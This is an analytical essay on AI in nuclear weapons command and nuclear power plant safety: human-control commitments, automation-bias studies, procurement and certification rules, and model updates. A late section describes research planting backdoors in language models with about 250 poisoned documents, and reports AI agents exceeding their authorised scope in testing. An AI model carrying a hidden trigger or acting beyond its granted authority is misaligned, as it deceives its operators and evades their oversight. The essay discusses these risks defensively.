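The United States promised in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States made a similar commitment in a UN working paper that year, although Shanahan notes that it does not mention AI. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to the warnings and assessments that come before it. But someone who merely forwards a machine's assessment also helps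 inform the president, and the wording doesn't require this person to be able to check it.

The State Department put the same wording into a draft of its international declaration on military AI, but according to Shanahan, the final version has no reference to nuclear weapons.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This non-binding statement is narrower than the American policy because it covers only the decision. US doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction (carrying out the decision). A government could use AI heavily in planning and situation monitoring and still honor the statement. Kimball warns that the speed of AI may endanger human oversight of the plans as well as the decisions. If software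 helped write the three options put before a president, the president would still make the decision but could choose only from those options.

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of messages from commanders and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. This protects the order and its transmission to the forces, but not the quality of the warning that prompts it. A bill introduced in 2023 by Senator Edward Markey and several House members proposed a firmer rule, a ban on federal spending to launch nuclear weapons through an autonomous system without meaningful human control. The bill would not have covered machine advice to the people deciding whether to launch either.

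The broadest text is resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It was the Assembly's first attempt to deal with AI in nuclear command, control and communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Mexico proposed it, and a committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations account of the vote. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, find it unsurprising that every nuclear weapons state either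 opposed the resolution or abstained, which implies that China abstained.

The Assembly's resolution demands "human control and oversight" of all NC3 systems, including those with AI. The Assembly also urges nuclear states to publish policies under which such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, which means that a human must give the order. "Oversight" comes closer to the ability to check advice, and it applies to sensors and networks as well as to the launch, but the Assembly doesn't define it. In the preamble, the Assembly expresses concern about shorter response times and automation bias, which both affect whether anyone would detect an error. It describes automation bias as affecting training data and the design of algorithms, although psychologists mainly study it in the people who read a machine's output.

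General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind states, even when the Assembly "demands" something. A state can vote against this one and still oppose letting a machine launch missiles. Three of the nine opponents had already promised in 2022 to keep humans involved in both informing and executing any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May, after four weeks of talks, without an agreed document, the third such failure in a row, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that the conference failed to address the link between AI and nuclear weapons. The American and Russian promises not to let a machine decide on a launch appeared only in national reports.

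In October, India told a General Assembly committee that it supports "the principle that the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", as quoted in The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans, not AI*. The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September, with another exchange due by November. ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) describes a proposal, also made in September, for the two countries to set up an alert system for AI problems that could threaten national security. An alert might help one government explain a malfunction before the other misreads it. As described, however, the system would not commit either country to any form of human control over its own weapons.

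| Commitment | A human gives the order | A human can check the advice | A human would detect an error in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy and the allied working paper, 2022 | Yes | Partly: "involvement" in informing the decision | No |
| US-China statement, 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| US defence authorisation act, fiscal year 2025 | Yes | Only for messages from commanders | No |
| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 (not binding) | Yes | Partly: undefined "oversight" | Named only as a concern |
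| Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, 2026 | No agreed text | No agreed text | No agreed text |
| India's statement, 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Proposed US-China alert system, 2026 | No | No | No |

A government could commit to planting errors in exercises and measuring how often officers notice them, even if it kept the results secret. It cannot guarantee that an officer will notice any particular error. Shanahan proposes a smaller step: national security leaders would require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. People would then know what to check, but he also warns that a real crisis may leave no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence.

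Robin Geiss, who heads the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, told reporters in October 2026 that AI is gradually entering early warning and information gathering, and that it is "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control". His institute has set up a centre on military AI, funded by the five major nuclear powers, and planned a new international forum. Those powers could discuss more demanding questions than who gives the order, starting with how each of them tests its officers.

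### Automation bias in pilots and doctors

Psychologists who study automation bias distinguish two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong recommendation even though other information contradicts it.

In 1998 Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues published an experiment with 25 airline pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. The pilots flew a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed, for instance by loading the wrong altitude. They missed about 55% of the failures, although each was visible on their displays. The simulator also gave a false message that an engine was on fire, with none of the other signs of a fire. Every pilot who received it shut the engine down, and about two-thirds later remembered at least one supporting sign that had never appeared.

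The false memories matter for any procedure in which one officer asks another what the instruments showed, because the officer who is asked could sincerely report a confirmation that never existed.

That experiment had no group of pilots flying without automation, so it can't show how many of the problems pilots would have caught unaided. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick included an unaided group in a 1999 experiment, in which students did a simplified flying task. Some students had a computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention, and the others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to give a prompt, students who had it responded correctly to 59% of events, while students without it responded correctly to 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. The students had far less training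 than missile-warning officers, so the exact rates don't apply to those officers, but the comparison shows that an aid can make people miss things they would otherwise have seen.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. Some recommendations supposedly came from an AI system and others from a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course might therefore leave an officer worse placed to judge AI advice than no course at all. This is a guess, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in knowledge,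 rather than training them. Their participants were also members of the public, who risked nothing by being wrong.

Medical studies come closer to the situation of an officer reading sensor data, because they involve professionals interpreting unclear evidence. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right in 20% of cases, the moderately experienced in 25% and the very experienced in 45%.

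A 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested how a language model's advice affected physicians' diagnoses. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of them received sound advice on six written cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. All were free to ignore the advice. Diagnostic scores averaged 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. The trial was small, and the researchers released it before peer review, but its result fits the older experiments.

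Planted errors were common in these trials, and half the cases given to one group of physicians contained one. In a good warning system errors would be rare, which probably makes them harder to catch. In an experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. If this applies to checking machine advice, people will catch a smaller share of the machine's errors as it makes fewer of them. The total number of errors may still fall, but a government can't assume that people will check the machine as well as they did in tests with many errors.

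### Tracing a circuit and trusting a model

No comparable experiment has tested how control-room operators use advice from an opaque AI system while running a real reactor. The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) base their concerns on long experience of how operators use ordinary equipment.

Operators learn to trust the meters and alarms on their panels because they are predictable and their faults are usually noticeable. Suppose a shutdown circuit needs high readings from two of its four pressure sensors, and only one reads high. An operator who knows the circuit can tell that it should not have triggered a shutdown yet, and that the sensor reading high is probably faulty. Comparing the sensors in this way, which regulators call a channel check, takes seconds and needs no expertise in software.

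A learned model might display "coolant pump 2: failure likely within 48 hours" while every reading from the pump looks normal. The model may be wrong, or it may have found a pattern that no person could see, which would be the reason for buying it. The operator cannot check the warning by tracing a circuit. Even with a list of the readings that most influenced the model, she could not tell whether it had weighed them correctly.

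The regulators worry that some operators will respond to this uncertainty by second-guessing everything the model recommends. The plant would then lose the benefit of the model, and operators may ignore a correct warning. The regulators also worry that other operators will become complacent. Because the model usually works well, these operators will assume it is always right and stop monitoring it, so they will no longer be an effective backup. The same operator might do both in turn, distrusting the model in the first month and deferring to it by the third year.

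When AI controls equipment, operators can also lose situational awareness, which is their knowledge of what state the plant is in and what it is likely to do next. Suppose an AI controller keeps the water in a steam generator at the right level while a pipe slowly leaks. It opens the supply valve a little further every few minutes, so the level stays steady and nobody looks closely. After three hours the valve is fully open, the level begins to fall and the controller hands over to an operator who didn't know about the leak and can't open the valve any further. If she had been controlling the valve by hand, she might have become suspicious an hour earlier.

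The three regulators want designers to settle in advance who notices that a person needs to step in, how the handover works, and when the AI may take control back. They also point out that when designers give a machine a job, they usually give a person the job of monitoring it. A plant will therefore underestimate its staff's workload if it counts only the work the machine has taken over.

Simulator research gives some reason to think that nuclear operators cope better than students do when automation fails. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but made people cope worse when it failed. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for this trade-off with licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator and did not find it, as they reported in their 2020 paper *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs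 in Complex Work Settings*. In later simulator work they reported that operators performed better when displays showed what the automation was doing, although the benefit varied with the type of automation.

The student results may well not apply directly to a control room, because professional crews know their plant, work in teams and practise for failures. But simulator studies can use only small numbers of crews, so they could miss a moderate effect. The automation in those studies also followed rules that operators could learn, so good results with it should not be treated as evidence about a model whose rules nobody can state.

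In February 1983, the protection system at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey signaled a shutdown, but the circuit breakers that release the control rods failed to open. An operator saw that the reactor was still running and shut it down by hand within about half a minute. The same breakers had failed three days earlier, but nobody noticed because an operator happened to shut the reactor down by hand at nearly the same moment.

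At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but operators thought it meant that the valve had closed. They took more than two hours to stop the loss. People can therefore misunderstand even a simple circuit in an emergency, but its simplicity lets engineers find out exactly what misled them and correct it, as the industry did afterwards.

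### Displays, training and second opinions

The three regulators suggest that AI systems may need new displays of uncertainty and alarms for questionable performance. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested a display of uncertainty in 2006 with 30 instructor pilots, who flew simulated approaches while an aid diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Half of them saw continuous updates of the aid's confidence, and the others knew only how reliable it was overall. The pilots who saw the updates stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a wrong response.

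Displaying a system's confidence is promising if that confidence falls when the system is likely to be wrong. But the display would make matters worse if a learned component stayed confident on unfamiliar data. Explanations have a similar weakness. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explaining an AI system's answers made people more likely to accept them, whether or not the answers were right.

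Experiencing an automated aid's failure may change people's behaviour more than hearing about one. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and the 20 hours of training did not protect Qazi's physicians. But in 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues had 24 participants manage a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults, and those who had experienced the aid failing during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards. Nuclear plants could readily use this finding because their operators already train regularly in simulators, where an instructor could make the AI adviser fail without notice. Plants would have to update the training whenever the model changed.

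Adding a second person is the most familiar remedy, but how much it helps depends on what that person sees. In the study from 2000, crews of two were just as likely as individuals to miss problems that the automation failed to report. If an adviser is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and a checker misses 40% of its errors, an error gets through once in 2,500 recommendations. A second checker who also misses 40%, independently of the first, would reduce this to once in 6,250. But if both read the same screen and find the same errors plausible, the second will catch almost nothing that the first missed.

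The second person should therefore form a judgement before seeing the machine's. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think first, including having them answer before the AI's suggestion appeared. These methods reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. A maintenance department could accept some annoyance and delay. A warning centre could too, if one team read only the raw sensor reports while another read the AI's assessment, but this takes minutes that officers may not have under launch on warning.

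### People make mistakes too

Defenders of automation can answer that people are a poor standard for judging machines. At Three Mile Island, emergency pumps started automatically, as designed, but the operators cut back the flow because a misleading instrument reading led them to think the reactor had too much water. About half the core melted. The automatic response was correct, and the operators' intervention turned a manageable fault into the worst accident in the history of American nuclear power.

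Nuclear engineers accepted long ago that some functions shouldn't be left to people. British designers have commonly followed a rule that a plant should need no human action in the first 30 minutes after a serious fault, because people under stress misread instruments and press the wrong buttons. Since people make mistakes too, occasional errors alone seem a weak reason to object to AI.

There is evidence that adding a person can make a good AI system perform worse. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better on its own. Adding AI tended to help when people alone outperformed it, but adding a person tended to reduce performance when the AI was better.

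The experimental results are a good argument against treating a human in the loop as a safeguard without testing how the human and machine perform together. They don't settle who should make a nuclear decision, because researchers could score every answer in the experiments and so establish whether the human or the machine was better. Nobody can do that for a president facing a missile warning or an operator in an accident that has never happened.

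The functions that engineers have automated, such as reactor shutdown, tend to have written rules and a safe state, while an AI adviser trained on data may have neither. Human error is a strong reason to automate functions like shutdown and to keep operators from switching them off too easily. When an adviser's reasoning is opaque, human error is a reason to compare how operators perform with and without it, including on cases where the adviser is wrong. A mistaken nuclear launch order may be impossible to take back, so human error is a better argument for giving leaders more time than for letting a machine decide.

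## Buying, certifying and updating AI for nuclear use

If a supplier changes an AI adviser, operators will have to relearn where it tends to go wrong. Nuclear organisations already have rules to prevent surprises like this when they buy, approve or replace anything that safety depends on. Engineers developed most of these rules for equipment such as pumps, relays and valves.

### How an American plant buys a valve

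Suppose a plant needs a new valve for a pipe connected to the reactor. If the pipe breaks, the valve has to close within ten seconds against full pressure and then leak very little. The NRC calls such a part a "basic component" because the plant relies on it to keep coolant in the reactor, shut the reactor down or limit the consequences of an accident.

The simplest course for a plant is to buy from a manufacturer whose quality-assurance programme meets Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations. Appendix B has 18 criteria, covering matters such as design, purchasing, testing and record-keeping. The plant can audit the manufacturer's programme and rely on it, instead of proving the quality of each valve itself.

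Part 21 of the regulations deals with defects discovered later. Suppliers of safety-related parts and services must have procedures for telling their directors about a defect, and the directors must then report it to the NRC in writing. If a valve maker discovers that a batch of springs is too brittle, plants with those springs can find out. But the NRC acknowledges that Part 21 has been hard to comply with since 1977, and that its inspectors kept finding the same problems despite its efforts to explain the rules.

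The nuclear market is small, and many manufacturers have stopped maintaining an Appendix B programme. A plant can still use an ordinary commercial valve that has gone through commercial-grade dedication. The NRC's *Commercial-Grade Dedication* page defines this as a process that gives reasonable assurance that an item will perform its safety function. The NRC then treats the item as equivalent to one made under Appendix B. The plant, the manufacturer or another company can do the work, and whoever does it becomes responsible for reporting defects.

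Engineers begin by establishing what the valve must do, under what conditions, and how it could fail. From this they choose its critical characteristics, the properties that they need to verify to be reasonably sure that it will work. These might include the alloy of the body, the thickness of its wall, the closing time and the leak rate, but not the colour of the handle. The NRC's *Inspection of Commercial-Grade Dedication Programs* describes four ways to verify them:

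1. **Tests and inspections after delivery.** Engineers measure the wall, analyse the metal and time the valve as it closes under pressure.
2. **A survey of the supplier.** An auditor visits the factory to check that it really controls the characteristics in question, for instance by tracing each casting to a batch of metal.
3. **Source verification.** An inspector watches a step that nobody can check afterwards, such as a weld inside a sealed body.
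4. **A performance record.** The buyer shows that the same valve has worked well in similar service. The NRC expects other evidence alongside this.

A buyer who relies on the manufacturer's certificate for a part's alloy has to establish that the certificate is valid. A matching part number and a certificate are not enough on their own. The NRC inspects how both licensees and their suppliers carry out these checks.

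### The same steps with a purchased model

A plant might want to buy a model that detects failing coolant pumps and rely on it for a safety function. This case is hypothetical, because in 2023 Muhlheim and colleagues found that plants were using AI only in work that wasn't safety-related, and that the American regulatory framework did not explicitly address AI. The NRC has had a guide on accepting commercial design and analysis programs since 2017, so software as such is not the obstacle.

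| Way to verify | Valve | Purchased model |
|---|---|---|
| Tests after delivery | Measure it and time it closing | Run it on recorded pump data that include enough real failures |
| Survey of the supplier | Check how the factory controls its metal | Check how the developer chose, labelled and protected the training data |
| Source verification | Watch a weld | Watch the training and the choice of the final version |
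| Performance record | Service of the same valve elsewhere | Service of the same version in similar plants |

Developers of large models usually keep the details of their training data secret. A plant can analyse the metal in a finished valve even if the maker keeps its casting method secret, but it can't recover a full list of training data from a finished model. The plant therefore can't be sure that the test cases were new to the model, or that the training data included pumps like its own.

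A critical characteristic needs a limit, such as a maximum closing time of ten seconds, but the supplier of a general-purpose language model typically offers some benchmark scores and reserves the right to change the service. The lack of a stable specification also undermines the reporting of defects. Part 21 defines a deviation as a departure from the technical requirements in the purchase documents. If those documents don't state how well the model must diagnose pumps, a wrong diagnosis isn't a deviation. If they specify 99% accuracy, one wrong answer in 100 still meets the requirement, and the plant would have something to report only after noticing that the error rate had risen above 1%.

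The survey depends on the supplier's cooperation. A large AI company has little reason to open its training process to auditors from a power company that accounts for a tiny share of its sales. If it refuses, the buyer can't use the survey or source verification, two of the four methods, because both take place on the supplier's premises. The performance record is also weak evidence, since a model released six months ago has at most six months of service.

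The nuclear industry has dealt with reluctant suppliers before. Power companies share the results of supplier surveys, so one visit can serve many buyers. For calibration and testing laboratories, the NRC lets a buyer rely on accreditation by a recognised body instead of doing its own survey, if that body has assessed the laboratory on site within the past 48 months. Something similar might work for AI developers, who may be more willing to admit one accreditor than dozens of power companies. But an accreditor needs a standard to check against, and the AI standards are still immature.

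A model is in one respect easier to dedicate than a valve, because copies of a model file are exactly alike. A buyer who tests five valves from a batch of 50 has to argue that the other 45 are the same. With a model, the buyer can check each copy using a cryptographic hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if anything in the file does. The most promising candidate is a small model that a supplier trains on the plant's own records and delivers as a file to run on the plant's computers, because the plant knows the data, can write the specification and can identify the version. It can do none of this with a chatbot accessed over the internet.

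### Certifying software for nuclear weapons

The U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1822A*, an earlier edition of the military standard on certifying American nuclear weapon systems, separates design certification from operational certification. The first covers software, equipment, procedures and facilities, while the second covers people and their units. The current edition, listed as NPFC's *Nuclear Compatibility Certification of Nuclear Weapon Systems, Subsystems and Support Equipment* (2017), sets out the analyses and tests needed to show that nuclear weapons are compatible with the systems that deliver them.

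NPFC's *Nuclear Certification Impact Statement (NCIS)* (2018) describes the short document that starts the certification process. In it, the programme manager explains a new system, or a change to existing equipment, software or procedures, and assesses whether it could affect nuclear certification. The officials responsible for certification then decide whether it does.

The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended 2022) sets the technical requirements for Air Force software. They centre on "critical signals", such as those that authorise, arm, launch or release a weapon, or make it safe again. Software that can originate or alter one of these signals, or block the command that makes the weapon safe, is "nuclear critical" and has to pass a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis.

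The reviewers who do this analysis must work for a different company or government organisation from the developers, with separate management and funding. The developers can't hire a former reviewer to work on the same software for at least three years. The reviewers look for sabotage as well as mistakes, and keep their test methods secret from the developers. They should finish by compiling the program themselves and comparing the result bit by bit with the delivered version. Civil dedication is less strict about independence, since a valve maker may dedicate its own valve.

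The manual does not mention AI or machine learning. Even so, several of its requirements would keep most learned components away from critical signals.

| Requirement | Effect on a learned component |
|---|---|
| Reviewers must be able to understand and audit the source code, even if a machine generated it | The code may be readable, but the model's behaviour depends on its trained numbers |
| Developers may use commercial or open-source software only if they have fully reviewed its source code, with limited exceptions | Suppliers of leading commercial models keep much of their code secret |
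| Software must not be able to modify its own instructions | This would probably rule out learning in service, but not a frozen model |
| General-purpose computers must not affect critical signals | Large language models normally run on such computers |
| Software that makes a weapon safe or cancels a critical signal must not use random execution | Many language models choose their words partly at random |

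The department's definition of software includes parameters and data files that affect how a weapon system operates, so it would probably include a neural network's trained weights. That would weaken a developer's argument that the network meets the source-code requirement because the program that runs it is short and easy to read. A reviewer could hardly audit a network with ten million weights, though it would be possible to audit one with ten.

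These rules protect the weapon and the order much better than the advice behind the order. The department exempts aircraft mission-planning software from nuclear safety certification, on the grounds that the operator establishes human intent by entering the targeting data. If an AI planning tool produced the wrong coordinates and the crew entered them, this would still count as human intent. The exemption makes sense for preventing unauthorised use, and other procedures may check the targets. But having a person enter the data does little against automation bias, because they can copy a number without checking it. The criteria also focus on software that handles weapons, so a classifier that helps officers decide whether an attack is under way seems to fall outside them.

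The rules may soon change. The Air Force held a conference in June 2025 to rewrite the manual and expected to publish the new version later that year, according to Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (Air Force Safety Center, 2025). The 2022 text was apparently still the published version in July 2026. Segura writes that the revision should help the Air Force keep up with emerging technology and give acquisition programmes more flexibility, but her article doesn't mention AI either. If the new manual allows learned components, its treatment of the source-code requirement will matter most, because independent reviewers need to be able to read what they are checking.

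### When an update is a new item

Approval applies to the version that was assessed. Configuration control means keeping the system identical to that version and assessing each change before making it. For parts, the NRC distinguishes a like-for-like replacement, which is identical to the original, from one that is only similar. Two valves that meet the same industry standard can still differ. If they do, engineers must evaluate whether the difference could affect the safety function, and must also verify the new valve's critical characteristics.

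By this test, a model that its supplier has updated is a new item, even if the product keeps its name. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested the March and June versions of GPT-4 on whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, though the June version did better on some other tasks.

An update can also make a system more accurate overall but less safe. Suppose the old version of a fault detector gets 100 of 10,000 test cases wrong and the new version gets 80 wrong, but only 30 cases are wrong in both. The new version has fixed 70 errors and introduced 50. If those 50 include a bearing fault that operators have learned to leave to the detector, the plant may be less safe than before. A buyer should compare the versions case by case, as well as by their overall scores.

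The Department of the Air Force says nuclear-critical software should go through the cross-check again if developers move it to a different processor or rebuild it with a different compiler, even if the source code hasn't changed. The repeat check should focus on what the change could have affected. The same precaution makes sense for neural networks, because processors can round numbers slightly differently, which may be enough to push a borderline case over an alarm threshold.

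The department also forbids developers from releasing small changes to nuclear-critical software as soon as automated tests pass, a practice called continuous delivery. They may update other software in a weapon system this way, provided that data flow only from the nuclear-critical software to the other software. The Air Force Safety Center can still order a new review when enough small changes have accumulated, even if the critical software has not changed. A power plant could use the same arrangement for an AI monitor that needs frequent updates, by letting it read plant data through a one-way link.

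Here is one way to apply these principles to a learned component in a plant:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| Same file, hardware and settings | Confirm the hash |
| Same file on a new processor or with new supporting software | Repeat the acceptance tests, with extra borderline cases |
| New alarm threshold, prompt or reference library | Evaluate the change and retest whatever it affects |
| Retrained model or new version from the supplier | Treat it as a new item and dedicate it again |
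| Same model for a new task | Grade the new use and choose new critical characteristics |
| Same model, but new pumps or sensors in the plant | Check for data drift and whether the old test cases still apply |

The last two changes are easy to miss because the software stays the same. NRC inspectors already check that the documents for a part dedicated by another company state any restrictions on its use. An approved model should come with similar restrictions.

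A licensee that repeats the assessment doesn't always have to go back to the regulator. Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations lets licensees make many changes without prior approval, but exceptions include changes that would more than minimally increase the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions. Engineers can compare failure records when they replace a valve, but when a model is retrained they may have no credible failure probability for either version, which makes it hard to show that any increase is minimal. A cautious licensee would then ask the NRC about every update, which would be impractical if the supplier retrains the model each month.

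The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes to an AI-enabled medical device along with the device. The manufacturer states what it intends to change, how it will test each change and what results it will accept. A nuclear regulator could try this with low-stakes uses, such as retraining a pump monitor on each quarter's records. Each round of tests would need some new cases.

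Refusing all updates is also risky. A frozen system gets no security fixes and may become less accurate as the plant ages. The supplier may also withdraw it. American reactors start with licences for up to 40 years and many have extended them to 60 or 80, while AI companies often retire a model within a few years. Anthropic, for example, has promised customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, which may be too little time to dedicate a replacement. A plant that has its own copy of the model can keep running it, although the supplier may no longer fix its faults.

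Weapon systems also stay in service for decades, and the Department of Defense's *DoDM 3150.02* (2014) provides for evaluating them against its nuclear surety standards throughout that time. A supplier that replaces its model every few months would be a poor match for such a system, even if the first version met the standards.

### AI in the purchasing department

The US Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies spare parts to the armed forces, including the nuclear forces, uses machine learning to identify risky suppliers. Much less is public about AI in purchasing at nuclear power plants. Plant staff already use language models to search documents and draft reports. Specifications and supplier records are the same kind of text, so staff could use the models for purchasing with little change.

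Counterfeit parts are a good reason to want help checking nuclear supply chains. In 2022 the NRC's inspector general reported that counterfeit, fraudulent or suspect items were present in operating American plants. Nobody knew how many, partly because plants have to report them only in limited circumstances. South Korea's nuclear operator disclosed in 2012 that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of parts. The following year the country's regulator ordered reactors to shut down over falsified test results for safety-related control cables.

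Software could catch some of this fraud by flagging batch numbers that repeat across unrelated deliveries, or test results from different years that match to the last decimal place. A person comparing thousands of certificates might miss both. But forgers can also use language models to produce certificates with fewer of these inconsistencies. Testing the part itself, for example by exposing a cable to heat and steam, remains the stronger check because it doesn't rely on the certificate.

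The value of supplier-screening software depends on how the buyer treats suppliers that pass. Suppose 20 of 2,000 suppliers sell counterfeits, and the software flags 90% of them along with 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 18 dishonest suppliers and 99 honest ones, and miss two dishonest ones. If the buyer inspects flagged suppliers more closely and the rest as before, the only drawback is the extra work. But if the buyer stops testing parts from suppliers that pass, the two it missed will face fewer checks than before.

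Using AI to draft specifications may be riskier than using it to screen suppliers. Suppose an engineer asks a language model to write the specification for replacement seals in two emergency cooling pumps. The model copies a temperature limit of 120°C from an old document about normal operation, but after a pipe break the seals would have to survive 170°C. The draft is ten pages long and reads fluently, and the engineer misses the error. The manufacturer's seals meet the specification and pass every test on arrival, because the inspectors test them at 120°C. Maintenance crews fit the seals to both pumps, which work normally until a pipe break overheats the seals and disables both pumps.

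The later checks in this example can't find the error because they all compare the seals with the specification. It has to be caught earlier, in the technical evaluation. An engineer should work out the critical characteristics from the plant's accident analysis before reading the model's draft, then compare the two. This reduces the time saved by using the model, but the model can still do the formatting, find the relevant standards and check that the document is complete.

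People also copy wrong numbers from old documents, and a model that compared every specification with the accident analysis might catch errors that a tired engineer would miss. Using a model to check specifications could therefore make purchasing safer, even though using it to write them could make purchasing less safe. A plant that uses AI for both tasks should not have a model check its own draft.

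### Tampering with data and software

A supplier's honest mistakes are easier to find than deliberate sabotage. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. The models behaved normally until a certain phrase appeared in the input, then produced gibberish. The number of documents needed was about the same for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Gibberish is easy to spot, and the researchers did not show that more dangerous behaviour would be as easy to plant.

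Acceptance tests are poor protection against a backdoor. A model could pass 46,000 representative test cases and still have a backdoor triggered by an obscure part number that none of them included. Buyers therefore have a reason to examine the history of the training data that doesn't apply to a valve, whose metal can't contain a hidden response to a specific trigger.

Attackers can also tamper with the software around the model. An AI product usually depends on many open-source packages, and model files in some common formats can run hidden commands when opened. A matching hash confirms that the plant received the file the supplier sent, but not that the file was free of tampering before it was sent.

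The Department of the Air Force recommends acquiring the tools that build weapon software through "blind buys", in which the seller doesn't learn that the customer is working on a nuclear weapon system. An attacker at the tool company then wouldn't know which copy to alter. A buyer could obtain a downloadable AI model this way, but it would be much harder with a hosted service, because users' questions would soon reveal who they were. The department also has reviewers obtain their own copies of the tools from the original source, so that a tampered copy at the developer doesn't deceive the reviewers too.

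The growing use of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, adds the risk that an agent will exceed its authority even when no attacker is involved. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026, describes agents that acted outside their authorised scope during testing that year. A plant that instructs a purchasing agent not to approve suppliers or alter certificates should therefore also deny it the passwords to do so.

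### Contracts and suppliers' limits

Only a few companies make the most capable models, so buyers are vulnerable if one of them raises prices, discontinues a product or gets into a dispute with the government. The Pentagon spread its risk in July 2025 by awarding contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but within a year it was in open conflict with one of them.

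The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

Neither of the disputed restrictions mentioned nuclear weapons, but nuclear attack did come up in the dispute. The Washington Post reported that a Pentagon official had asked whether the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude, to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the US. A defence official claimed that Anthropic's chief executive had suggested calling the company to work it out. Anthropic denied this and said it had agreed to missile-defence uses. There is no public sign that the two sides were arguing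 about AI in the command of American nuclear forces. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would presumably cover a machine that launched nuclear weapons by itself, but US policy already rules that out.

The dispute is a warning for anyone who plans to build a commercial model into a nuclear system. The Pentagon had six months to phase out Anthropic's products. That might be enough time to replace an office assistant, but a replacement in a certified weapon system would need its own certification as a new item. Both sides have reason to worry, because a supplier can restrict a lawful use in the middle of a crisis and the military can demand uses for which the supplier considers its model unreliable. They would do better to settle the permitted uses before certification, while either side can still withdraw easily.

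A power company faces milder versions of the same problems and can deal with several of them in the purchase contract. It can insist on a fixed version, early notice of changes and a copy of the model it can keep running if the supplier withdraws. It can also require the supplier to report newly discovered faults, since Part 21 doesn't oblige a commercial AI company to do so unless it agrees to supply a basic component. The contract should specify where the supplier processes the plant's documents, because American law restricts the export of nuclear technology. A supplier of specialised nuclear software might accept all these terms. If a supplier refuses, the plant can still use its product to search manuals and draft letters, but shouldn't rely on it for a safety function.

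## Safety culture and AI-written safety documents

Most of the purchasing rules for safety equipment don't apply to software that only sorts reports or drafts documents. But engineers learn what is wrong with a plant largely by reading and writing documents, so software that does some of this work can change how well they understand the plant. Nuclear organisations treat this kind of risk as a matter of safety culture.

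### What safety culture means

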